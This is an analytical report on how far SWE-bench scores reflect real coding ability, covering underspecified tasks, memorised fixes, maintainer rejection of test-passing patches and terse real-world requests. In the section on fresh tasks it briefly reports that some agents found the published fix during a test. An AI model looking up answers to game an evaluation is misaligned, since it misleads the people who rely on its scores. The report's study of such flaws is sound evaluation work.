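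More detailed hints can give away the solution. One task asks for a function that finds a suitable language setting on a computer. The short hint gives the function's name, file and inputs. The full version is 13 times as long and also specifies which command to run, which settings to prefer and which error to report. In a separate test, adding descriptions like these raised DeepSeek's score from 29.4% to 72.1%. Some of that increase may come from clearer requirements, but the agent also had much less to work out.

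The problem may be easier to avoid while a benchmark is being designed. Ding checked four more benchmarks and found unstated names or paths in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or summaries by language models. There were almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes the required behaviour from public standards and working programs, such as the official tests for the programming language Lua. Its reviewers then confirm that everything the benchmark grades either appears in the instructions or follows from one of those sources. This works better for software with a public standard than for ordinary bug reports, where the user may describe only a symptom.

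### Why the direction of the error matters

For somebody choosing a coding agent, accepting a wrong patch is a more serious error than rejecting a correct one. A score of 78.8% would lead them to expect about one patch in five to be wrong on similar work. If the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* are right, the figure for that agent is closer to two in five. The additional bad patches are also hard to notice because their tests pass.

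Rejecting a correct patch can do more harm in a safety decision, because it hides something a model can do. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and it warned in its July audit that flawed benchmarks can distort safety cases, which are a company's arguments that a model is safe to release.

The slow progress on Verified before February 2026 shows how this could happen. If all 82 faulty tasks had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and it had risen by only six points in six months. The models may have been solving nearly all the fair tasks, but someone using those scores to judge how soon models could work unsupervised might have concluded that progress was slowing and a fifth of the tasks were still too difficult. The models had also passed some of the faulty tasks,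 so no one could tell from the score alone how capable they were.

A buyer needs to look closely at patches that passed, while a safety team needs to look at those that failed. OpenAI's February audit was better suited to the safety team because it covered only tasks that o3 sometimes or always failed. If o3's patches for a task had passed in all 64 runs, the reviewers would not have seen that task, even if the patches were wrong.

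## How much of a score is memory of the answer?

A model can pass a test that requires an unstated name if it saw the original fix in training. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid with SWE-bench. Companies train language models on large amounts of public text and code, and all 12 of the benchmark's projects are on GitHub. One bug fix can appear in the issue, the pull request, the project's history, every later version of the code and the release notes, which summarise what changed in each version. The SWE-bench dataset, which is also online, contains another copy.

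Most AI companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model has seen from what it can reproduce. But the training data for StarCoder, an open model for writing code, is public. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search of that data that found leaked material from 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

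Exposure can help in several ways, and the Django username bug illustrates them:

- **Recalling the fix.** The model remembers that this pull request replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`.
- **Knowing a later version.** The model has read newer Django code, where both patterns already end in `\Z`. It can write the same thing without ever having seen the pull request.
- **Knowing the project.** The model remembers which file contains Django's username checkers and goes straight to it.

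Knowing the project is real expertise, which any regular contributor to Django also has. A model's knowledge of Django is useful to someone who works on Django, but much less useful to a company with its own private code. Remembering the fix or a later version of the code doesn't help with a new bug, because nobody has written either yet.

### The check from 2023

Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination in the original SWE-bench paper by comparing models' scores on tasks from before 2023 and tasks from 2023. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Scores also differed little for ChatGPT-3.5 and the two models the researchers had trained. Only GPT-4 did clearly worse on the newer tasks, falling from 1.63% to zero, but it was tested on just a quarter of the benchmark. The researchers called the result "largely promising" because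 it suggested that models were not simply reproducing newer versions of the code.

The scores were too low for the comparison to detect much. The percentages imply that Claude 2 resolved 99 of 2,034 older tasks and 11 of 260 newer ones. At a resolve rate of about 5%, the 95% margin of error on 260 tasks is 2.6 points either way, so half of Claude 2's score could have come from memory without showing up in the comparison.

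Current models can't be compared on seen and unseen tasks, because the newest tasks date from 2023 and the models have trained on much later data. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.069 between the year of a task's pull request and the share of the top ten systems on the Verified leaderboard that resolved it, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. This doesn't rule out memorization, because none of the tasks are too recent for the models to have seen.

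### What OpenAI's probe recovered

In February 2026, OpenAI tried to get models to reveal what they remembered of the tasks in Verified. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and could change its approach based on the answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed. When the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

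All three models reproduced fixes or task text from memory for at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in how much this would help an agent.

Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the username bug, django__django-11099, and a request for the task text and the patch. It described the bug and wrote out the fix, with `\Z` in both places and the correct line numbers. An agent that remembered this much would hardly need to read the repository. Gemini's version of the issue was slightly wrong, because it proposed the pattern that Django eventually merged, while Grosse had also suggested changing the start of the pattern.

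Claude Opus 4.5 quoted from memory a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they are still in the earlier version of the repository that an agent works on. Quoting them word for word is strong evidence that the model was trained on them, but remembering them would save an agent little more than the search needed to find them.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of an issue's title, which said that Django's login code shouldn't query the database "when username is None". It named the right file and function and reproduced the condition the real fix added. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition at the start of the function, while the real fix put it after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version could therefore lock out users who log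 in that way.

Knowledge of a later Django version had a clearer effect on django__django-14725. The tests for this task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that "hidden tests will check new behavior". Django added it in version 4.1 and described the change in its release notes. With the parameter's name, GPT-5.2 could write code that the tests could call, even without remembering any of the patch.

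OpenAI gave this as an example from the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified. Memory may account for fewer points than that, since some of the solutions could have been lucky guesses, or for more, since it could also have helped GPT-5.2 on ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model recalled or how much recall added to its score.

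### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked for one file that the fix had changed. The models could not see the repository or even a list of its files. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76%. Accuracy was lower on tasks that the models were less likely to have memorized:

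| Tasks | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| 200 others from SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% |
| 245 from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas | Below 53% |

In 27% of the Verified tasks, the issue mentioned the right file. The pattern remained among issues without file paths or import statements.

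The models' low accuracy on other popular projects suggests that they know SWE-bench's projects unusually well. The smaller difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weaker evidence that they remember particular tasks, because reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess.

Another test gives better evidence that models remember specific tasks. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix had changed and had models rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the real code (a token is a word, symbol or piece of a word). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 18.1% on projects outside SWE-bench. Familiarity with a project should have helped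 with its newer issues too, so the higher overlap on Verified probably comes from models having seen that particular code.

Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a change can be only a line or two, which a good programmer could sometimes guess. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so the results don't show how often the models would have matched code they had not seen.

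Prathifkumar and colleagues repeated the file-finding test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but asked for all the files that each fix had changed. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and with two sets of tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new ones. Both models showed much the same pattern. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

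| Tasks | Found every file from the issue alone | Found at least one file from the issue alone | Found at least one file with a list of file names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues stress that the models did up to six times better on Verified than on the other sets, and conclude that they had probably trained on its tasks. But the largest ratios come from the measure that requires a model to find every file the fix changes. Most fixes in Verified change a single file, so finding one correct file is usually enough. On BeetleBox, the model often found one file and missed others. When scoring required only one correct file, its accuracy on Verified was only about twice as high as on the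 other sets.

When the model was also given a list of file names, it did slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on Verified, and the gap between Verified and the other two sets shrank to 15 points or less. Much of its advantage on Verified therefore seems to have come from knowing where Django and the other projects keep their files, which an agent on SWE-bench can find out by listing them.

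### From exposure to points

Neither study measured how many tasks the models could resolve, and recall alone does not show how much memory adds to a score. A model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. Suppose memory helps on a share e of the tasks. If the model passes a share p₁ of those tasks with its memory and would pass p₀ without it, then

points added = 100 × e × (p₁ − p₀)

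For example, suppose a model remembers the fixes for 18% of the tasks and passes all of those tasks. Memory adds 3.6 points to its score if it would have passed 80% of them anyway, and 10.8 points if it would have passed only 40%. The same amount of recall therefore usually adds less to a stronger model's score. Tasks like the one with `edit_only` are an exception, because skill helps little if the model doesn't know the name.

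*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring the effect. Human experts first revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked its answers for details it had not yet been given. Every model showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and recalled specific parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

They then disguised the repositories and ran the benchmark again. A program between the agent and the repository replaced the project's own names (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals. The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered functions in the relevant files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. After changing the code, they ran the tests to check that the bug was still there and everything else still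 worked.

They used mini-SWE-agent for every model and averaged the results over three different disguises:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks only | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini model's drop can't be compared with the others because the model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other models, changing the names alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2.0. The agents also needed more steps, mostly to explore the repository. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch.

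The disguise may also lower scores by making the code harder to read, since even a human would struggle with a class called `LedgerSuite` that handles database queries. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried the disguise on 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without it, which supports their explanation. But on Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes under the disguise, and the same loss here would be fewer than five tasks. One model's result on so few tasks cannot rule out that confusing names caused some of the drop on Verified.

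The drop of 6 to 11 points is therefore a rough estimate of how much familiarity with the projects raised three models' scores. It may leave out some of the benefit of remembering a fix, since a model could still recognise a bug from a reworded description. Chen and colleagues also did not test the models that score above 90%.

Anthropic did examine one of those models in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude-based checker estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any model in the comparison. At its standard threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the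 improvement.

That is reasonable evidence that the newer model is better, although Anthropic was checking its own product. It does not show how much memory contributed to either model's total. If both models gained ten points from knowing Django well, the gap between them would stay the same, and a checker that looks for memorized patches would not detect the gain. Anthropic also saw signs that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder flagged tasks, which the older models had failed to solve.

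A direct measurement would require training two otherwise identical models, one without any material from the 12 projects. None of these studies did that, and few organisations could afford it for a leading model.

### Fresh, private and newly written tasks

Jimenez and colleagues suggested continually adding tasks newer than a model's training data. SWE-bench's tasks stayed fixed, but SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live use this approach. According to *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), both collect issues and set up environments automatically.

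*SWE-rebench* (2025) marks results that may have benefited from leaked tasks. It also runs all the models itself, with the same simple scaffold and prompts, which removes much of the uncertainty about scaffolds that affects scores on Verified.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified but only 17.27% on the SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. Disguising the repositories in Verified lowered the score by only 11.2 points, so memory does not explain the whole gap of 29.5 points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between the tasks, since those in Verified are mostly small and clearly described.

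Fresh tasks are also scarce. With 110 tasks and a score of 17%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Scores from different months are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, and tasks stop being fresh once a new model has trained on them. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that some agents have also found the published fix during a test, so the answer can leak even if the task was not in the training data.

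Private repositories protect against all three forms of memory, including familiarity with the project, while they stay private. SWE-bench Pro includes commercial tasks for this reason. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults. Ganhotra points to "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how other companies' models performed. Testing a commercial model also usually requires sending the code to the company that runs the model, so the code's owner has to trust that company not to train on it.

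Newly written tasks, like those in DeepSWE, have no merged fix for a model to remember. But they take expert time to produce, and their solutions can leak once published. OpenAI recommends putting published tasks behind a password and adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the material and remove it from their training data, though this works only if they filter for it.

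Models can soon memorize tasks that are public. In February 2026, no model that OpenAI tested could reproduce a complete reference patch from SWE-bench Pro word for word. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a note beside its Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without the tasks that showed signs of memorization. But *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out that Anthropic did not identify those tasks or give the score without them. Ganhotra wants companies to publish a separate score for the cleaner part of a benchmark whenever there is one.

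## Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

Tests check what a program does, but maintainers also have to read, extend and repair the code for years. METR (2026) asked maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI patches that had passed the tests, and the maintainers rejected most of the patches. They also rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had already merged, so some of the rejections only reflect disagreement among reviewers. After correcting for that, METR estimated that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

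### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest, a tool for testing Python code. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified.

The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests, plus 31 that had failed, which METR used for a separate check. They also reviewed the reference patches for 47 randomly chosen tasks.

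METR put each patch in a private copy of the project's code as it stood at the time of the issue, and the maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub. They knew that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to one they would merge.

Some of the rules favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

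METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter after seeing several attempts at the same issue. It spread these attempts over separate rounds, and the chance of acceptance changed by 1.6 percentage points from one round to the next, well within the margin of error.

### Correcting for disagreement between reviewers

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, or 68%. They may have rejected the other 15 because their tastes differed from those of the colleagues who originally approved them, or because their projects' standards had changed since.

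METR therefore treats 68% as the best result a system could expect. Suppose a share q of a model's patches are as good as the human ones, and that maintainers accept 68% of those and none of the rest. Then

acceptance rate = 0.68 × q, so q = acceptance rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no correction because every reference patch passes the tests.

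On average, the five models' test scores were 34.9 points above their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points above the corrected ones. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If the models pass the tests on T% of the tasks and the maintainers accept M%, then

T − M = 34.9

T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives T ≈ 58 and M ≈ 23, or 33 after correction. The corrected gap is about 42% of the passing patches, which METR describes as roughly half.

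The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's standard error of 2.7 points for the corrected gap doesn't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already in their projects. If so, 68% is too high a baseline for unfamiliar code of the same quality, and the real gap is somewhat smaller.

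Many of the human patches the maintainers sent back needed little work. The human patches averaged 90% on the progress scale, and about 85% of them reached at least 80%. METR repeated the comparison, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and reached 80% progress. The raw gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, but the corrected results were much the same. The maintainers' objections therefore went beyond small points they would also have raised with a colleague.

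### Reasons for rejection

Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed the problem but broke other code. The mildest complaint was poor code quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of outcomes changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. They accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although fewer of Opus 4's patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

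METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take people.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
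| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The direction of the difference is clear, but the exact times are uncertain. The tasks in Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate. The last column also appears to use the maintainers' uncorrected decisions, which would make the models look worse.

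Better tests would catch some of the rejected patches. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top of the leaderboard, about half of the 42% in METR's study. The two studies covered different patches, though, so the comparison is rough.

### Is the gap growing?

After correction, acceptance rates rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero.

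The estimate is also based on only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on Verified when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores, though that result is noisy too.

Even if the gap really widened, that would not prove that code quality was falling behind. If maintainers always rejected 42% of passing patches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed the tests on about 32% of the tasks, would have a gap of 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed on about 66%, would have a gap of 28 points, even though its passing patches were no worse.

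The evidence that a gap exists is stronger, since it appeared in all three projects. It was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Because the gap varied so much, three projects are too few to predict its size in the other nine, which include Django, the source of nearly half of Verified.

### First drafts and old issues

The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the reviews, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches when reviewers request changes. The reference patches had already been through that process, so METR was comparing agents' first drafts with people's finished work. METR says better prompting or feedback could probably fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

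This matters more for judging the agents than the benchmark, because SWE-bench counts the same first drafts as solved. METR's acceptance rates are probably too pessimistic for a developer who is willing to send a patch back once or twice, but more realistic for someone who plans to merge patches without reading them.

The reviews also lacked the automated checks that normally report a pull request's failing tests and style errors before anyone reads the code. METR could not keep these checks running on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. In a live project, an agent could have read the reported style errors and fixed them before the review.

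### What about the patches that failed?

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where a patch failed the tests but the maintainers would have accepted it. OpenAI, by contrast, found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited.

The two samples were very different. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR's 31 patches came from its pilot work and a later check, and were not a random sample. METR's study also included weak models, which fail many tasks that have fair tests.

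Among stronger systems, failures are concentrated on tasks with questionable tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that the top 30 leaderboard entries had 2,434 failing patches on tasks whose tests both judges considered too strict, and 812 on tasks that neither judge flagged. On the strict tasks, 90% of the failing patches failed only the fail-to-pass tests and broke nothing the other tests checked, compared with 51% on the unflagged tasks. METR's assumption therefore becomes less safe as models improve.

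OpenAI's engineers also checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers decided whether to merge a particular patch. A patch could fail an unfair test and still be a poor patch.

With one issue out of 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The agents failed the tests on about 42% of the tasks. At that rate, the maintainers would have accepted patches on another 8% of all tasks, or 12% after correction, which would cut the gap from 24 points to about 12. METR's result for the passing patches doesn't depend on the assumption. The averages above imply that the maintainers accepted about 39% of those patches, compared with 68% of the human patches.

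### The pilot on larger changes

METR (2025) had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, using 18 issues from its trial of whether AI tools make experienced developers faster. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

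Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in its main functionality.

One of the 18 tasks was to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji made up of several characters. The project's 26 test cases call the function with different inputs and check what it returns. They don't check whether the agent wrote the documentation that the project requires.

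The passing patches were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring one up to standard, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task.

The pilot is weaker evidence than the 2026 study because its reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects and knew that an AI had written the code. They also counted missing tests as a fault, which the later study did not. Both projects have strict contribution rules, so the same patches might have been good enough for a small company's internal tool.

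### Turning review comments into tests

Repeating maintainers' reviews for every new model is slow and expensive. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned some of what reviewers ask for into tests.

The 303 tasks are based on review comments from merged pull requests. A language model picked out requests that a program could check, and an agent then built a bug in a different project where the same request would make sense. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. It also has two sample patches, one that fixes the bug but violates the requirement and one that satisfies both. People inspected every task that passed the automatic checks.

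In one task, a program exports tables to a file format that can't hold complex numbers, but the program accepts them without warning. The agent has to make the program report an error instead. The added requirement is that the message must name the unsupported data type, which makes the fault much easier for a user to find.

He and colleagues ran four models with mini-SWE-agent, once with the requirement in the instructions and once without it:

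| Model | Patches that fixed the bug, when told the requirement | Of those, broke the requirement | Share that broke it when not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 221 (34.3%) | about 49% |

The 34.3% is the fairer measure of the agents, since they could see the requirement. When they couldn't, failing the second set of tests was partly bad luck, as it is when a SWE-bench test requires a name that isn't in the issue. A maintainer could still reject such a patch, but an agent that can ask questions or read the review would have a chance to fix it.

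Telling the agents about the requirement did not make them better at fixing the bug. GPT-5.4-mini fixed it in 61.7% of the tasks when told and 71.6% when not. Each model made only one attempt per task in each setting, so some of that difference may be chance. The hardest requirements for the three stronger models included applying a fix to related cases beyond the one reported, and releasing files or other resources after use.

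These figures don't measure how often agents break requirements in everyday work. He and colleagues chose situations in which a natural fix could break the requirement, which raises the rate. They also left out requests about naming, formatting and documentation, which human reviewers routinely make.

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks from SWE-bench Verified itself, including 182 from Django. They extracted design rules from old code reviews and had three language models vote on whether each patch followed them. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests on about 77% of the Verified tasks in the study, but it passed the tests and satisfied every applicable rule on only 35%. On the other 42%, its patch passed the tests but either broke a rule or had no rule that applied to it. Human experts agreed with the models' verdicts in 80.8%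 of a sample, so the results on rule-following are less certain than the test results.

One of their examples can be judged without a model. A bug in Django produced duplicate results from a database. Django's maintainers merged a short fix that called `distinct()`, then removed it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years until another contributor solved it differently. The agent with Gemini 3 Pro also called `distinct()`, and its patch passed all of SWE-bench's tests.

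### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of METR's study with models from 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out at the time that the study already lacked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The article also reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, thinks AI abilities double every three to six months and that even a tenfold gap therefore closes quickly.

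By that reasoning, the maintainers' time horizon would take 8 to 16 months to grow from 8 minutes to 50, the level that the tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this assumes that the ability to write acceptable code improves as fast as the abilities METR usually measures with automatic scoring. The trend in the 2026 study was too uncertain to establish that.

There are good reasons to expect some improvement. METR (2026) said in February that AI tools were probably speeding developers up more than before. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described fast progress in METR's own tests of public models. But in SWE-Gate, which provides the most direct evidence on whether a 2026 model meets review requirements, GPT-5.5 still broke a stated requirement in three of every ten patches that fixed the bug.

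Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building command-line windows into other programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that within the past year AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This is one person's impression of one project, and even the better fixes may still need changes before he merges them.

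## Do benchmark tasks resemble what people ask agents to do?

Each patch that METR's maintainers reviewed answered a detailed issue from a well-known open-source project, and the agent's work ended when it submitted the patch. People who use coding agents often write a line or two, reply to what the agent does, and work on code that nobody outside their company has seen. Short requests lower scores modestly, and private code seems to lower them somewhat more. Spreading a task over several messages makes it more expensive but has no clear effect on success.

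### What people leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark issues with requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of nearly 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first message of each session and kept the 718 in which a person asked for a bug fix or new code. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify the contents of each message and of 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

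In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems contained so little information.

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and similar details | 3.3% | 25.9% |
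| New features: why the user wants the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The tone differed too, with 87% of the real requests casual and 94% of the benchmark problems formal. Length differed less, probably because some developers pasted error messages or code into their requests. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks.

These figures describe what people type, but an agent may work from much more detail. Kim and colleagues had removed 523 of the 1,589 first messages that asked for a fix or new code, a third of the total, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote in its planning mode, where it drafts a plan before changing any code. A developer who uses this mode may type one vague sentence, but the agent then writes the code from a detailed plan.

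### One task in two versions

To measure the effect of wording, Kim and colleagues rewrote the text of benchmark problems but kept the same repository, tests and reference patch for every version of a problem. GPT-5.4 assigned each line to one type of information, then rephrased the text in the casual, direct style of SWE-chat, leaving code and error messages unchanged. The researchers could then leave out one type of information at a time. Garg and colleagues had earlier turned benchmark issues into user-style requests, but they changed several properties at once, so their study could not show which ones mattered.

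This only works if the original problem contains every type of information. Kim and colleagues found 403 such problems, including 101 for which they filled in missing software details. They dropped 22 in a quality check, which left 381 sets of versions covering 192 bug fixes and 189 new features.

One of them comes from Sphinx, whose glossary reported a duplicate entry for "mysql" because another entry had the same name in different capitals:

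| | Full version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Included | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing." |
| The error message | Included | Included |
| What should happen instead | Included | Left out |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | Included | Left out |
| Software versions | Included | Left out |
| Other context | Included | Left out |

With the short version, the agent has to decide whether Sphinx should treat the two spellings as separate terms or as one term that no longer causes an error. Either choice would get rid of the message.

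Seven models attempted all 381 tasks three times with mini-SWE-agent, once with the original text and once with versions as sparse as the real requests:

| Model | Original text | Realistic text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
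| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average loss was 6.4 points, or about 14% of each model's successes. It was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

The best model and the two weakest kept their places, but in the middle of the table MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second. It had been one point behind Qwen3.7 Plus and finished half a point ahead. Kim and colleagues found this shift statistically significant, but they tested only one of 21 possible pairs, and among that many pairs one or two will usually look significant by chance.

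### Which missing information mattered?

The casual style made almost no difference. When four of the models got all the original information in casual wording, their scores on bug fixes did not change on average, and their scores on new features fell by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

For bug fixes, the important part of the request was what the program should do instead. Leaving it out lowered the four models' scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the software versions and the other context lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the effect was clear for only one of the models. The smaller effect makes sense because a feature request already describes what the user wants the program to do.

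A developer who reports a bug can help an agent by adding a sentence about the correct behaviour. Only about one in twenty of the real bug reports included such a sentence.

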